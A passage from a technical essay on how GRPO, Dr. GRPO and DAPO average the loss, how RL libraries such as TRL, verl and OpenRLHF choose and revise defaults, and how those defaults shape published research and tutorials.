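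Both reasoning projects had reported the same growth in length with PPO that DeepSeek saw with GRPO. All of these runs may have shared the same bias, in which case the PPO results were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be.

The correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the answer's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. It doubles the update when four of eight answers are correct (standard deviation 0.5) and triples it when only one is correct (0.33).

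Without these two divisions, little about GRPO is original. Liu and colleagues show that the corrected advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the best answer's advantage is 0.67 under RLOO and 0.50 under Dr. GRPO, and the other three advantages shrink in the same proportion.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model gave much shorter wrong answers than the GRPO model, with about the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the benefit as better use of tokens. They saw a similar difference in length with a three-billion-parameter Llama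 model that had extra training on mathematical text.

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so these runs can't show how much each contributed. The length division is the more likely cause because it would produce the effect seen on wrong answers, but a run that changed only the averaging would have shown whether it was.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and reports evidence from a supervised method similar to GRPO. A model trained with this method on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. This fits the explanation, although training on incorrect answers could lengthen outputs for other reasons.

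The bias probably explains only part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH problems with those of its base model. The average wrong answer had grown from 1,039 characters to 8,206, and the average correct one from 621 to 4,965, about eightfold in both cases. Dividing by length should favor shorter correct answers, so it doesn't directly predict that they would grow just as much. Some of their growth may come from harder problems that the base model couldn't solve. A habit of writing at length may also spread from wrong answers to correct ones, since the same policy writes both and correctness is determined only after an answer is finished.

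### The quoted gains on AIME 2024

Dr. GRPO is also known for producing a model that scored well on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100s, and the resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, solved 43.3% of the problems.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) presents this as the effect of the averaging alone, reporting that Dr. GRPO gained 7.3 points over SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 points over PRIME-Zero-7B "with no change to data, model, or algorithm". If that were right, this one-line code change would improve scores more than most new algorithms do.

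The paper on Dr. GRPO doesn't support the claim. These are the scores it reports, in percent:

| Benchmark | Oat-Zero-7B (Dr. GRPO) | SimpleRL-Zero-7B | PRIME-Zero-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| MATH500 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| Minerva | 30.1 | 27.6 | 36.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Average | 51.4 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

Oat-Zero's actual lead on AIME is 16.6 points over SimpleRL-Zero and 26.6 over PRIME-Zero. The figures in *Rollout Cards* most likely come from a misread table, because they match the results of subtracting the two models' Minerva scores from Oat-Zero's AIME score and then swapping the models.

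The larger problem is that other groups trained the other two models with their own recipes, such as PPO for SimpleRL-Zero. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the averaging, whichever numbers one uses. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 43.3% means 13 solved and 26.7% means 8. PRIME-Zero did better than Oat-Zero on MATH500 and Minerva.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found that the prompt format, which is not part of the algorithm, can easily change such scores. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% on the five benchmarks with Qwen's own prompt template and 38.2% with the bare question. That 11.7-point gap is more than twice Oat-Zero's average lead over SimpleRL-Zero.

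### What DAPO changed

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University came to the same line of code while trying to match the score of 47 on AIME 2024 that DeepSeek had reported after applying its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary GRPO reached only 30 with the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details, and worked out a set of changes that raised their score to 50 in half as many training steps.

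DAPO drops the KL term and changes four other things:

- **Clipping.** With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so that rare tokens have more room to grow.
- **Groups with no signal.** If every answer to a problem is correct, or every answer is wrong, DAPO discards the group and samples other problems until the batch is full. Yu and colleagues call this dynamic sampling.
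- **Truncated answers.** Code normally marks an answer as wrong if it reaches the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first left such answers out of the loss. They then added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.
- **Averaging.** DAPO averages over all tokens instead of within each answer first.

Their reason for the last change differed slightly from Liu and colleagues'. They had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's averaging barely penalized. They also worried that the policy would learn too little from good long answers.

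Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and averaged each score over 32 attempts at every problem:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Truncated answers left out of the loss | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit as well | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty as well | 41 |
| Averaging over all tokens as well | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling as well (full DAPO) | 50 |

Averaging over all tokens added one point of the 20-point gain, and dynamic sampling added eight. The order may matter, because two earlier changes for truncated answers had already dealt with some of the excess length. A single point is also hard to tell from chance, because the paper gives only one score for each configuration, and Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones during training. They kept the new averaging mainly because it made training more stable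 and the growth in length healthier.

### Where the averaging matters little

If all the answers in a batch have the same length, the three ways of averaging differ only by a constant factor. The differences should therefore be small for tasks with short answers of similar length, and large for reasoning problems where one attempt takes 500 tokens and another 15,000. TRL's GRPO trainer cuts answers off at 256 tokens by default, which limits how much their lengths can vary.

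Changing how the loss is averaged does not always change an experiment's conclusions, even for long reasoning. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones. The length bias could have distorted this comparison, because it pushes models towards short answers when they train on correct ones and towards long answers when they train on wrong ones. The performance trends stayed the same when the researchers repeated the experiments with Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO.

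Together with the one-point difference in DAPO's table and the similar accuracy in Liu and colleagues' own test, this suggests that the averaging usually has a modest effect on how many problems a model solves. The evidence that it affects answer length is much stronger. Length matters because users pay for every token and researchers have taken long answers as evidence of reasoning.

### Several losses under one name

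TRL's documentation for version 0.22.1 lists four values for `loss_type`, the setting that controls averaging. "grpo" averages within each answer first, and Hugging Face does not recommend it because of the length bias. "dr_grpo" divides by a constant. "dapo", the default, averages over all tokens in the batch, while "bnpo" averages over the tokens on each device separately.

According to Pan, the current default dates from August 2025. The earlier default was "bnpo", according to a reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a Hugging Face forum thread from around July 2025. Like the current default, it differs from the formula in *DeepSeekMath*.

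With "bnpo", the loss depends on how answers are divided among GPUs. If one GPU processes the two wrong answers from the earlier example together, all 1,100 tokens count equally. If each answer has its own GPU, each GPU averages over its own answer, and a token in the long answer again counts a tenth as much as one in the short answer. Hugging Face notes that "bnpo" is equivalent to the original GRPO loss when each device processes one answer. A user who reduced the batch size to fit a large model into memory could therefore have reintroduced the length bias without changing any loss setting.

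The August change therefore affects users differently. With TRL's default of eight answers per device, the old and new averages are fairly similar. With one answer per device, the same script used the original GRPO loss before the change and token-level averaging after it.

The current defaults in TRL's GRPO trainer don't match any one paper. The trainer averages the loss as DAPO does but still divides by the standard deviation, as *DeepSeekMath* did, although Liu and colleagues advise against this. It has no KL term, and it keeps the clipping limit at 0.2 in both directions. To reproduce the original method, a user has to set `loss_type` to "grpo", as the recipe in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* does. Even that recipe sets β to 0.001, from DeepSeek's later work on R1, instead of the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

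Choosing "dapo" changes only the averaging, so it does not give a user the full DAPO method. The higher clipping limit and the treatment of truncated answers have their own settings, both off by default, and Hugging Face lists dynamic sampling as not supported in TRL. Dynamic sampling came with the largest gain in Yu and colleagues' table. Published work also uses the name loosely. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on understanding short video dramas, adopts DAPO as its training algorithm but notes in an appendix that it omits dynamic sampling.

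Other libraries made the choice separately. In verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, last updated in May 2025, the default is "token-mean", an average over all tokens, and every GRPO example uses it. According to the page, the original paper averaged within each answer, which can be unstable when answers are long. So for a few months in 2025, someone who ran GRPO in verl and then in TRL with one answer per device was using two different losses by default, and the difference didn't have to appear in either script.

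This is harder to notice because frameworks give the same setting different names. According to Pan, DAPO's higher clipping limit is `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF. In October 2026, Pan found that five of the seven frameworks studied supported token-level averaging and six supported Dr. GRPO, so most users can now choose, provided they know the options exist.

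Masters and colleagues find that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF have different defaults for averaging, clipping and filtering out groups with no signal, and they call these differences silent. That is a little unfair to the maintainers of TRL and verl, who document their averaging and explain why it departs from *DeepSeekMath*. But it is a fair description of the papers that use these libraries, where readers may learn only that "we trained with GRPO."

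Masters and colleagues also count five incompatible versions of GRPO in a single TRL configuration file, and conclude that results from two papers can't be compared unless both name the version. Four are the values of `loss_type`. The fifth is a separate setting for whether the code computes probability ratios per token or per answer. It can be combined with any of the four, so more than five versions are possible.

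Their conclusion is too strict for a comparison of accuracy on short answers, where the versions give nearly the same results, but it is right for any study of how long a model's answers become. If a 2025 paper reports that answers grew during GRPO training in TRL, a reader needs to know the library version, the value of `loss_type` and, for the older default, the number of answers on each device. Few researchers would think to report the number of answers per device as part of the algorithm, because it is a memory setting.

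## How libraries choose and revise their defaults

About five months after two papers criticized GRPO's original formula for averaging the loss, TRL's maintainers changed the default in their GRPO trainer. Few papers have that much effect, and most published methods never even become an option in a widely used library.

### From paper to default

Pan measured how often frameworks add published methods. The study covers seven frameworks (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL) and 6,939 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that mention language models and reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. Pan classified 1,598 of these papers as proposing a general method, meaning one that is the paper's main contribution and isn't tied to a single task. Pan then used a program to extract the frameworks' options after every change to their main code and match them to a catalog of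 65 methods. Pan also searched the code for citations of the papers and found nine general methods that the program had missed.

By October 2026, 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3%) were available in at least one framework. Seven were available in three or more, and only one was an unconditional default. That one appears to be DAPO, which Pan's catalog lists as the source of two of TRL's GRPO defaults, a KL coefficient of zero and averaging over tokens.

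Pan sorts the inclusions into six tiers, which differ in how much the user has to do:

| Tier | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | Averaging over tokens in TRL |
| Conditional default | Turns on a related feature | TRL's correction for differences between the probabilities from vLLM and from the training code |
| Core option | Selects an algorithm | GSPO in verl, which uses one probability ratio per answer |
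| Switch | Changes a setting of the main algorithm | DAPO's higher clipping limit in TRL |
| Experimental code | Imports a trainer from a separate part of the library | Geometric-mean policy optimization in TRL |
| Recipe | Finds and runs a worked example | DAPO in verl |

The number of general methods published per quarter rose from 72 to 386, but the number from each quarter that reached a framework within 180 days stayed between five and seven. The share that did so fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

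Frameworks that adopted an algorithm did so quickly, with a median of 30 days from the paper's first version to the framework's main code. Pan contrasts this with scikit-learn, a library for conventional machine learning, whose rule of thumb for adding an algorithm is three years since publication, 200 citations and wide use. By the three-year criterion alone, DPO would have become eligible in May 2026 and GRPO would not yet be eligible.

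GRPO itself took much longer than the median. Pan dates its first appearance in any of the seven frameworks to January 20, 2025, nearly a year after *DeepSeekMath* introduced it and in the same month as DeepSeek-R1. RLOO, published in the same month as GRPO, took three months. The libraries probably added GRPO more because of interest in DeepSeek-R1 than because of the original paper.

### What maintainers accept

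To find out what sets the successful methods apart, Pan compared 31 that reached a framework with 150 that didn't, all from 2025.

| | Reached a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a policy of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
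| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

Small changes to the loss probably do well because they fit the existing code. A new clipping limit needs one more setting, and users who leave it alone notice no difference. A new training stage may need its own loop, which someone has to maintain as the rest of the library changes. The advantage doesn't seem to come from writing less code. The pull requests that added methods had a median of 88 lines for coefficients, 80 for new loss terms and 141 for pipeline changes.

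If so, libraries are better at revising a method's numerical and algorithmic choices than its structure. They tend to make structural changes by adding a new trainer beside the old one, as TRL did for DPO and GRPO. TRL made DAPO's averaging a default, but it is the only framework Pan studied that lacks DAPO's dynamic sampling, which changes how the trainer collects answers and produced a much larger gain.

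The gap in model size has several possible explanations. Maintainers may trust results from large models more, large runs may expose problems that small ones don't, or well-known companies may get more attention. Favoritism towards a maintainer's own company can explain only part of the gap, because it persisted when Pan left out every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks. Among the remaining papers, 6 of the 19 successful ones had trained a large policy, compared with 9 of the 119 others. Six papers are too few to say how large the difference is.

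Maintainers rarely turn a method down in public, mainly because few people propose one. Pan searched 26,960 issues, pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and discussions on GitHub. For 1,500 of the 1,561 general methods that no framework adopted, no thread linked to the paper or gave its identifier or full title. Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12.

The frameworks also differ in who adds new methods. Pan used people who had already merged a pull request in the framework as a proxy for its maintainers. They opened 13 of the 23 pull requests that added recent methods to TRL, but only 1 of 27 in verl. TRL's maintainers declined or redirected 10 of 18 proposals for other methods, often citing low demand or the work of maintaining them. In verl, 12 of 20 such proposals were still open and 7 had lapsed.

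The most important limit on these figures is that they count the methods frameworks include, not the methods people use. A recipe that no one runs counts the same as a default. Five frameworks offer REINFORCE++, another method without a value model, but none of the 13 technical reports on large open-weight models that Pan read mentions using it. Those reports may be incomplete, and only four name one of the seven frameworks as the training system.

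Pan's comparison is also observational, so it can't show that making a method smaller or testing it on a larger model would help it get into a library. Maintainers may have considered many of the 1,500 methods that have no thread, because chat groups and companies' internal discussions leave no public trace. The 1,598 methods don't include variants of DPO or new ways to train reward models, so the study provides good evidence about GRPO's defaults but little about how libraries came to keep the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO's β of 0.1.

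### When other projects depend on a default

A default becomes harder to change as more people build on it. In the post on TRL version 1.0, Hugging Face explains that Unsloth and Axolotl had built directly on TRL's trainers, so any renamed argument or changed default became "someone else's incident". Other developers were already treating the research project as shared infrastructure, although its maintainers hadn't decided to make it that, and version 1.0 made the commitment official.

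Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists a β of 0.0 for GRPO, the same as TRL's. Unsloth also used to override the user's β with zero when the user selected the DAPO loss. Its developers replaced the override with a warning in a pull request, but the code still raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28. TRL leaves that limit at 0.2 for the same loss, so selecting DAPO can produce different training runs in the two libraries.

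A copied default doesn't update when the original changes. EasyDeL's *grpo config* combines a β of 0.04, the KL coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*, with the "dapo" loss, which uses an averaging method that TRL adopted later. The 0.04 could have come from the paper or from an early version of TRL, which used the same value. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the combination matches neither paper.

### Stable and experimental code

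TRL's maintainers responded by splitting the library into a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part follows semantic versioning, a convention in which a change that could break existing code requires a new first number, such as a move from 1.x to 2.0. Anything in the experimental part may change or disappear in any release without notice, according to the package's PyPI page.

Hugging Face keeps untested methods separate from stable ones in TRL. It says that refusing every untested method would leave TRL out of date within months, but making them all stable would break projects that depend on TRL whenever a method turned out badly. The maintainers decide which methods to promote by weighing the effort of maintaining each one against how much people use it. A method can therefore become stable because it is widely used or because it is easy to maintain, and neither shows that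 it trains better models.

The maintainers limit their work partly by duplicating code. Long stretches of the GRPO and RLOO trainers are almost identical line for line. This duplication makes each trainer easier to read and change by itself, but changing a setting in one doesn't change it in the other, so the maintainers have to remember to change both.

TRL now classes PPO as experimental. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the move under version 0.26.0, in late 2025, along with several other trainers. The current documentation places PPO at `trl.experimental.ppo`, while GRPO and RLOO are stable. TRL's developers originally built the library to provide PPO, but they do not promise that the next release will include it. Pan found that TRL had already removed three other experimental trainers. Pan's catalog lists PPO as available in the other six frameworks but omits TRL, although TRL still has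 the trainer.

This was at least the second major change for PPO users. In version 0.12.0, according to Hugging Face's *Major and breaking changes*, the maintainers removed the original PPO trainer and renamed its replacement from PPOv2 to PPO. The old trainer started β at 0.2 and adjusted it during training. The new one defaults to 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, and has no setting for an adaptive coefficient. A run described only as "PPO in TRL with default settings" could have used either trainer.

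The trainer can work despite its experimental label. Hugging Face reports a test on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model, in which GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, up from 33.0% for the fine-tuned starting model.

Some of its settings are nevertheless outdated. The trainer still clips the value model's predictions and sets λ to 0.95, although Ahmadian and colleagues got higher rewards with λ at 1. It uses K1 for the KL penalty by default but also offers K3. PPO puts the penalty in the reward, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments, training with K3 in the reward collapsed at every β they tested. They used RLOO's baseline instead of a value model, so PPO might behave differently, but the documentation lists K3 without a warning.

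### One default that changed and one that didn't

GRPO's β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, is the clearest example of a revised default. It was originally 0.04, according to a reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. TRL's maintainers set it to zero 73 days after the DAPO paper appeared. By version 0.22.1, Hugging Face cited DAPO, the Dr. GRPO paper and Open-Reasoner-Zero as its reasons and described leaving out the KL term as common practice. The change was probably easy to accept because published evidence and other researchers' practice supported it, and it saved memory.

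The March 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that criticized GRPO's averaging also argued against dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. More than a year later, Hugging Face's documentation still listed this division as the default (`scale_rewards` set to "group"), and repeated their warning that it gives some problems too much weight because of their difficulty. The documentation also mentions a proposal from a paper on Lite PPO to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

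Suppose a batch contains two problems with eight answers each. On the harder problem one answer is correct, and on the easier one four are. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The table gives the advantage of a correct answer under each setting:

| `scale_rewards` | Harder problem | Easier problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "group" (default) | 2.65 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| "batch" | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.75 |
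| "none" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

Both alternatives remove the extra weight that the default gives to the harder problem. If the reward for a correct answer were 10 instead of 1, the first two rows would stay the same, but the advantages in the last row would become 8.75 and 5.00. Hugging Face notes that a drawback of "none" is that the size of the updates depends on the scale of the rewards. After upgrading TRL, a user whose reward function gives scores out of 100 could find that a learning rate that used to work now makes training unstable.

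Keeping "group" is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, because two papers recommend different replacements and Liu and colleagues' main experiment didn't test this division separately. However, "batch" avoids the problem with reward scales, and the maintainers could have made it the default if they found the evidence for it convincing. The documentation gives a reason to be careful with "none" but doesn't explain why "group" is still better than "batch".

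### Protection for users, or for old choices

Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* lists one changed default, which determines whether vLLM generates answers for the GRPO and RLOO trainers in the same process as training or on a separate server. The guide includes instructions for users who relied on the old value. The maintainers had deliberately spread the breaking changes over earlier releases and had already revised the defaults for β and loss averaging in 2025. The absence of loss changes from the guide therefore doesn't necessarily mean they were cautious about altering what people's scripts train.

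TRL's default loss also seems to have changed after version 1.0. Version 0.26.0 added the KL correction from DeepSeek-V3.2 as an option, and documentation from around version 1.6 still showed it off by default. In Pan's snapshot from October 2026, TRL applied the correction whenever β was above zero. If both records are right, the maintainers changed the default after promising stability, and users with a KL penalty trained without the correction for months after it became available.

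Stability matters most for changes that produce no error. If a trainer moves to another part of the library, scripts that import it from the old location fail, and their owners notice at once. But a script that relies on the default β still runs after that default changes from 0.04 to zero, and it trains a different model. The documentation can also be out of date. Hugging Face's GRPO page gives "sequence_mask" as the default way to handle mismatches with vLLM, but the list of options just below still marks "token_truncate" as the default. "sequence_mask" discards an answer if the mismatch is too large, while "token_truncate" keeps it and limits the weight of the affected tokens.

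Reproducibility is a good reason to announce changes to defaults, but a weaker reason to avoid them. PyPI still lists TRL releases back to 0.0.1, so a researcher repeating an experiment with its original defaults can usually install the same version if the paper names it. Old releases won't always work with new models, and people who use TRL through another tool may not know which version they have. Even so, reproducing old results doesn't require every new user to train with old settings.

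The stronger reason to worry about old defaults is that maintainers may not learn when one needs attention. TRL's maintainers judge demand partly by the number of requests, and Pan found very few. Dynamic sampling, the most requested method, received eight requests across all seven frameworks in 21 months. Users reported a training failure in 48 of 7,075 issues and discussions. Five of those reports mentioned a drift in answer length and three mentioned a growing KL penalty, although keyword searches may have missed some.

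Training can run without errors and the reward can keep rising despite a biased average or a faulty KL gradient, so users have little reason to report either problem. Libraries revised GRPO's defaults after researchers had found the problem through mathematical analysis or left the component out of their own runs. A default whose harm is harder to see could stay for years because no one complains. Hugging Face plans to have TRL warn users during training when, for example, the rewards in a group hardly differ or too many updates fall outside the clipping range. Such warnings would help with failures that show up in the training metrics, but a length bias would need a warning about the setting itself, like the one Unsloth prints for β.

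## How defaults entered newcomers' research

TRL's maintainers can count requests for new methods, but they can't see which settings people leave at their defaults. Research papers are the best public record of those choices. Authors often list their settings in an appendix, and some add that they used the library's defaults for everything else.

### Settings in nine papers

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's pretraining data affects what reinforcement learning does to it. They pretrained models on mathematical text that included sets of solved problems, each set in a recognizable format, such as a Python function or an explanation in plain language. They then used OpenRLHF to train the models on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In most PPO runs, the model soon wrote nearly all its answers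 in one of the formats.

One paper lists 15 settings in an appendix and uses OpenRLHF's defaults for the rest. It describes one of those defaults in detail: OpenRLHF puts the KL penalty in the reward for PPO but in the loss, with the K3 estimator, for GRPO. The experiments used KL coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

With β at 0.01, the PPO model kept writing some answers in plain language, while the GRPO model still settled on a single format. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because of where the penalty was placed. But they don't report training GRPO with the penalty in the reward, which OpenRLHF also supports, so their explanation is still a guess. A reader who didn't know about the placement could easily have attributed the difference to the algorithms themselves.

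Researchers at Apple gave less detail about the defaults they kept. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) developed LinEAS, which makes a model's output less toxic by adjusting its internal activations instead of retraining it. As a strong comparison, they also trained models with TRL's PPO. The reward came from the same toxicity classifier they later used to evaluate the results. They searched over six PPO settings and used TRL's defaults for the rest.

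β wasn't one of the six. Rodríguez and colleagues chose the settings that gave the least toxic text at a perplexity close to that of LinEAS. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.) β affects the same trade-off. They also don't give TRL's version. Their table includes `ppo_epochs`, a name from the older PPO trainer, so β probably started at 0.2 and adapted towards a divergence of 6, but a reader has to know the library's history to work that out.

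They didn't keep every default, though. Their best PPO runs made 20 passes over each batch, and the options they tried didn't include TRL's default of four. The untuned β matters most for their claim that LinEAS matched or beat PPO on two of four models when both methods learned from only 32 toxic sentences. With 1,024 sentences, PPO produced less toxic text than LinEAS on all four models, so tuning β would only have increased its lead.

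In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) list their PPO settings without justifying them. They edited the weights of five models so that the models rarely refused harmful requests, then checked whether ordinary further training brought the refusals back. The edit kept an average of 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after PPO with a modified version of verl.

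A model whose weights barely change will keep almost any behavior, so the PPO result depends on how much the settings let the weights change. The learning rate was 1e-6, a tenth of the rate for fine-tuning, and training lasted about 420 updates instead of 1,024. Along the direction that Glass and colleagues had edited, PPO changed the weights about a third as much as fine-tuning did. They decline to compare the two kinds of training formally because the data and settings differ. Even without that comparison, a PPO run with a higher learning rate is needed to show whether the edit survives PPO in general or only this amount of PPO training.

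They give β as 0.001 but don't say whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss. They ran one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain their results, but all five runs used the same settings, so the repeats don't show whether different settings would change the refusal rate.

Searching for better settings doesn't guarantee a fair baseline either. In one comparison of a new method with trlX's PPO on 12 reasoning tasks, researchers tried 16 combinations of learning rate and β on one task, then used the best combination for all 12. The best learning rate, 0.0001, was the lowest of the four they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. On five of the tasks, PPO did no better than the model it started from.

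Another group searched settings much more widely with DeepSpeed-Chat while trying to stop a chatbot's answers from growing longer without getting better. They varied the learning rate, β, the clipping range, a cap on rewards and the number of answers collected before each round of updates. With the cap on rewards, clipping ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both gave better results than the usual 0.2. They couldn't say how to choose these settings, because the best results came from changing all of them together.

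The papers on DPO, Zephyr and trlX, and Xu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO, have similar gaps:

| Paper | What the authors varied | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | β | The placement of the KL penalty, which they describe |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Six PPO settings | β, as part of "TRL's defaults" |
| Glass and colleagues | The random seed, in one condition | Their PPO settings, listed without reasons |
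| Rafailov and colleagues | The PPO baseline, with TRL's defaults and with tuning | DPO's β for summaries, which they say they hadn't tuned |
| Tunstall and colleagues | The number of passes | β at 0.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Three additions to PPO | DPO's β and learning rate |
| Havrilla and colleagues | The number of trainable layers | β, for which they report two different values |

All these authors varied something rather than just running a script and publishing the result. But they tended to vary numbers rather than structure, and they often left unchanged the choice that bore most directly on their conclusion.

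These nine papers can't show how common the problem is. They are useful examples because they contain enough detail to be sorted, which probably makes them better than average.

The papers also don't show what newcomers do. Sham Kakade, who co-wrote *Echo Chamber*, helped develop conservative policy iteration, the 2002 method from which PPO takes the unclipped form of its objective. The Apple researchers had published on activation steering, but an expert in steering can still be new to PPO. Calling any of them newcomers would require checking what they had published on reinforcement learning, because a job title or a copied setting isn't enough evidence.

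### What courses and guides explain

Many people first see these settings in a tutorial. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the Hugging Face course's chapters on GRPO and TRL as good introductions, "measured in hours". A course that short can't include a justification for every value in its code.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes a complete PPO configuration for TRL. Seven of the values match the defaults that Hugging Face lists for TRL 0.1.1, including a clipping range of 0.2, a λ of 0.95 and a weight of 0.1 on the value model's loss. The initial β is 0.05 instead of the default 0.2.

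The guide's code was already out of date when the guide appeared, because TRL's maintainers had replaced the PPO trainer it uses. The code creates the trainer from a configuration, a model, a tokenizer and a dataset, as in Hugging Face's documentation for the original PPO trainer. In Hugging Face's current example, `ppo_epochs` has become `num_ppo_epochs`, and the user sets the number of mini-batches instead of their size. Someone who copies the guide's code into a new installation will get an error. If they rename settings until it runs, they will be using a different trainer, with a fixed β.

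Roitman explains some of the choices. A table gives typical values for seven settings and the effect of getting each one wrong, and λ has its own section. But the table omits the limit on changes in the value model's predictions and the weight on its loss, and the code comments beside these two settings do little more than repeat their names. Even for β, Roitman explains what the setting does but not why the typical range is 0.01 to 0.1.

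Some of the explanations are wrong, which may be worse than giving none. After deriving the DPO loss, Roitman writes that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and a small β keeps it close to the reference model. The derivation implies the opposite. A reader who wanted to keep the policy closer to the reference model would lower β from 0.1 and let it move further away. The derivation also uses the Bradley-Terry formula without discussing what it assumes about judges.

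The guide's worked PPO step has a similar problem with units. Roitman gives 3 to 8 as a typical KL divergence averaged over tokens, which is close to the recommended target of 4 to 8. TRL's target of 6 was for the total over a whole answer, which is about 0.01 per token for an answer at the guide's 512-token limit.

Codefinity, a commercial learning site, has a shorter example that trains a 560-million-parameter language model. It sets β to 0.2, the value in TRL's film-review demonstration, and the comment beside it says only that β controls the strength of the penalty. The batch size is 16, compared with 256 in the demonstration.

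Students can also learn RLHF without a library trainer. *ARENA in 12 weeks* is a guided course based on ARENA, a curriculum for people who want to do technical work on AI alignment. Each week combines an explanation with ARENA's own exercises. The material on RLHF covers PPO, a reference model, a KL penalty and a value model built into the policy. In a from-scratch exercise of this kind with GPT-2, the objective might be

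L = L_clip − c₁ L_value + c₂ S − β KL

where L_clip is PPO's clipped term, L_value is the error in the value predictions, and S is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Someone who writes code for each term will understand PPO far better than someone who calls a trainer. Even so, the formula has already settled that there will be a value model, and that the KL penalty goes in the loss instead of the reward, where OpenAI and TRL put it for PPO. Structural choices can therefore spread through an equation as easily as through a library.

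Tutorials can become outdated without producing an error. One GRPO notebook was tested with TRL 0.17, but its install command doesn't specify a version. TRL's maintainers later changed the default β and loss averaging for GRPO. Anyone who runs the notebook now gets the new defaults for any setting it leaves out, and may train a different model from the one it originally produced.

Some teaching material examines these defaults. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert covers what happens with and without the KL penalty and notes that best practices differ for verifiable rewards. Hugging Face cites studies to justify GRPO's default β of zero on the same page where users look up the setting. Its list of recipes is less reliable. The list's code for *DeepSeekMath* includes a comment that the paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters, but the paper gives both β and the group size.

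In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn less from explicit rules than from worked problems, which he later called exemplars. A physics student who has solved problems about an inclined plane learns to see other situations as similar. By working through the problems, the student also learns where the method stops applying. A published PPO configuration can serve as an exemplar too, but someone can run it many times without learning where it stops applying.

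### Four premises

The worry about newcomers depends on four premises:

1. A library makes a choice in advance.
2. Newcomers keep that choice.
3. Their results depend on it.
4. Their papers don't test it.

If all four conditions hold for the same choice in the same paper, the paper has an untested assumption. If the paper still states or defends that assumption, readers can at least object to it.

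The first premise is true of all the libraries, although the default can depend on the version, as with GRPO's β in TRL. People also copy choices from equations and guides, so a default that appears in a paper may not have come from a library.

There is very little evidence for the second premise. The appendices show that some researchers keep some defaults, and the tutorials show that beginners see old values in code, but neither shows what beginners do with those values. A proper test would compare researchers publishing their first reinforcement learning paper with more experienced researchers who used the same library in the same year with similar computing budgets. If both groups kept the same defaults equally often, inexperience wouldn't be the cause.

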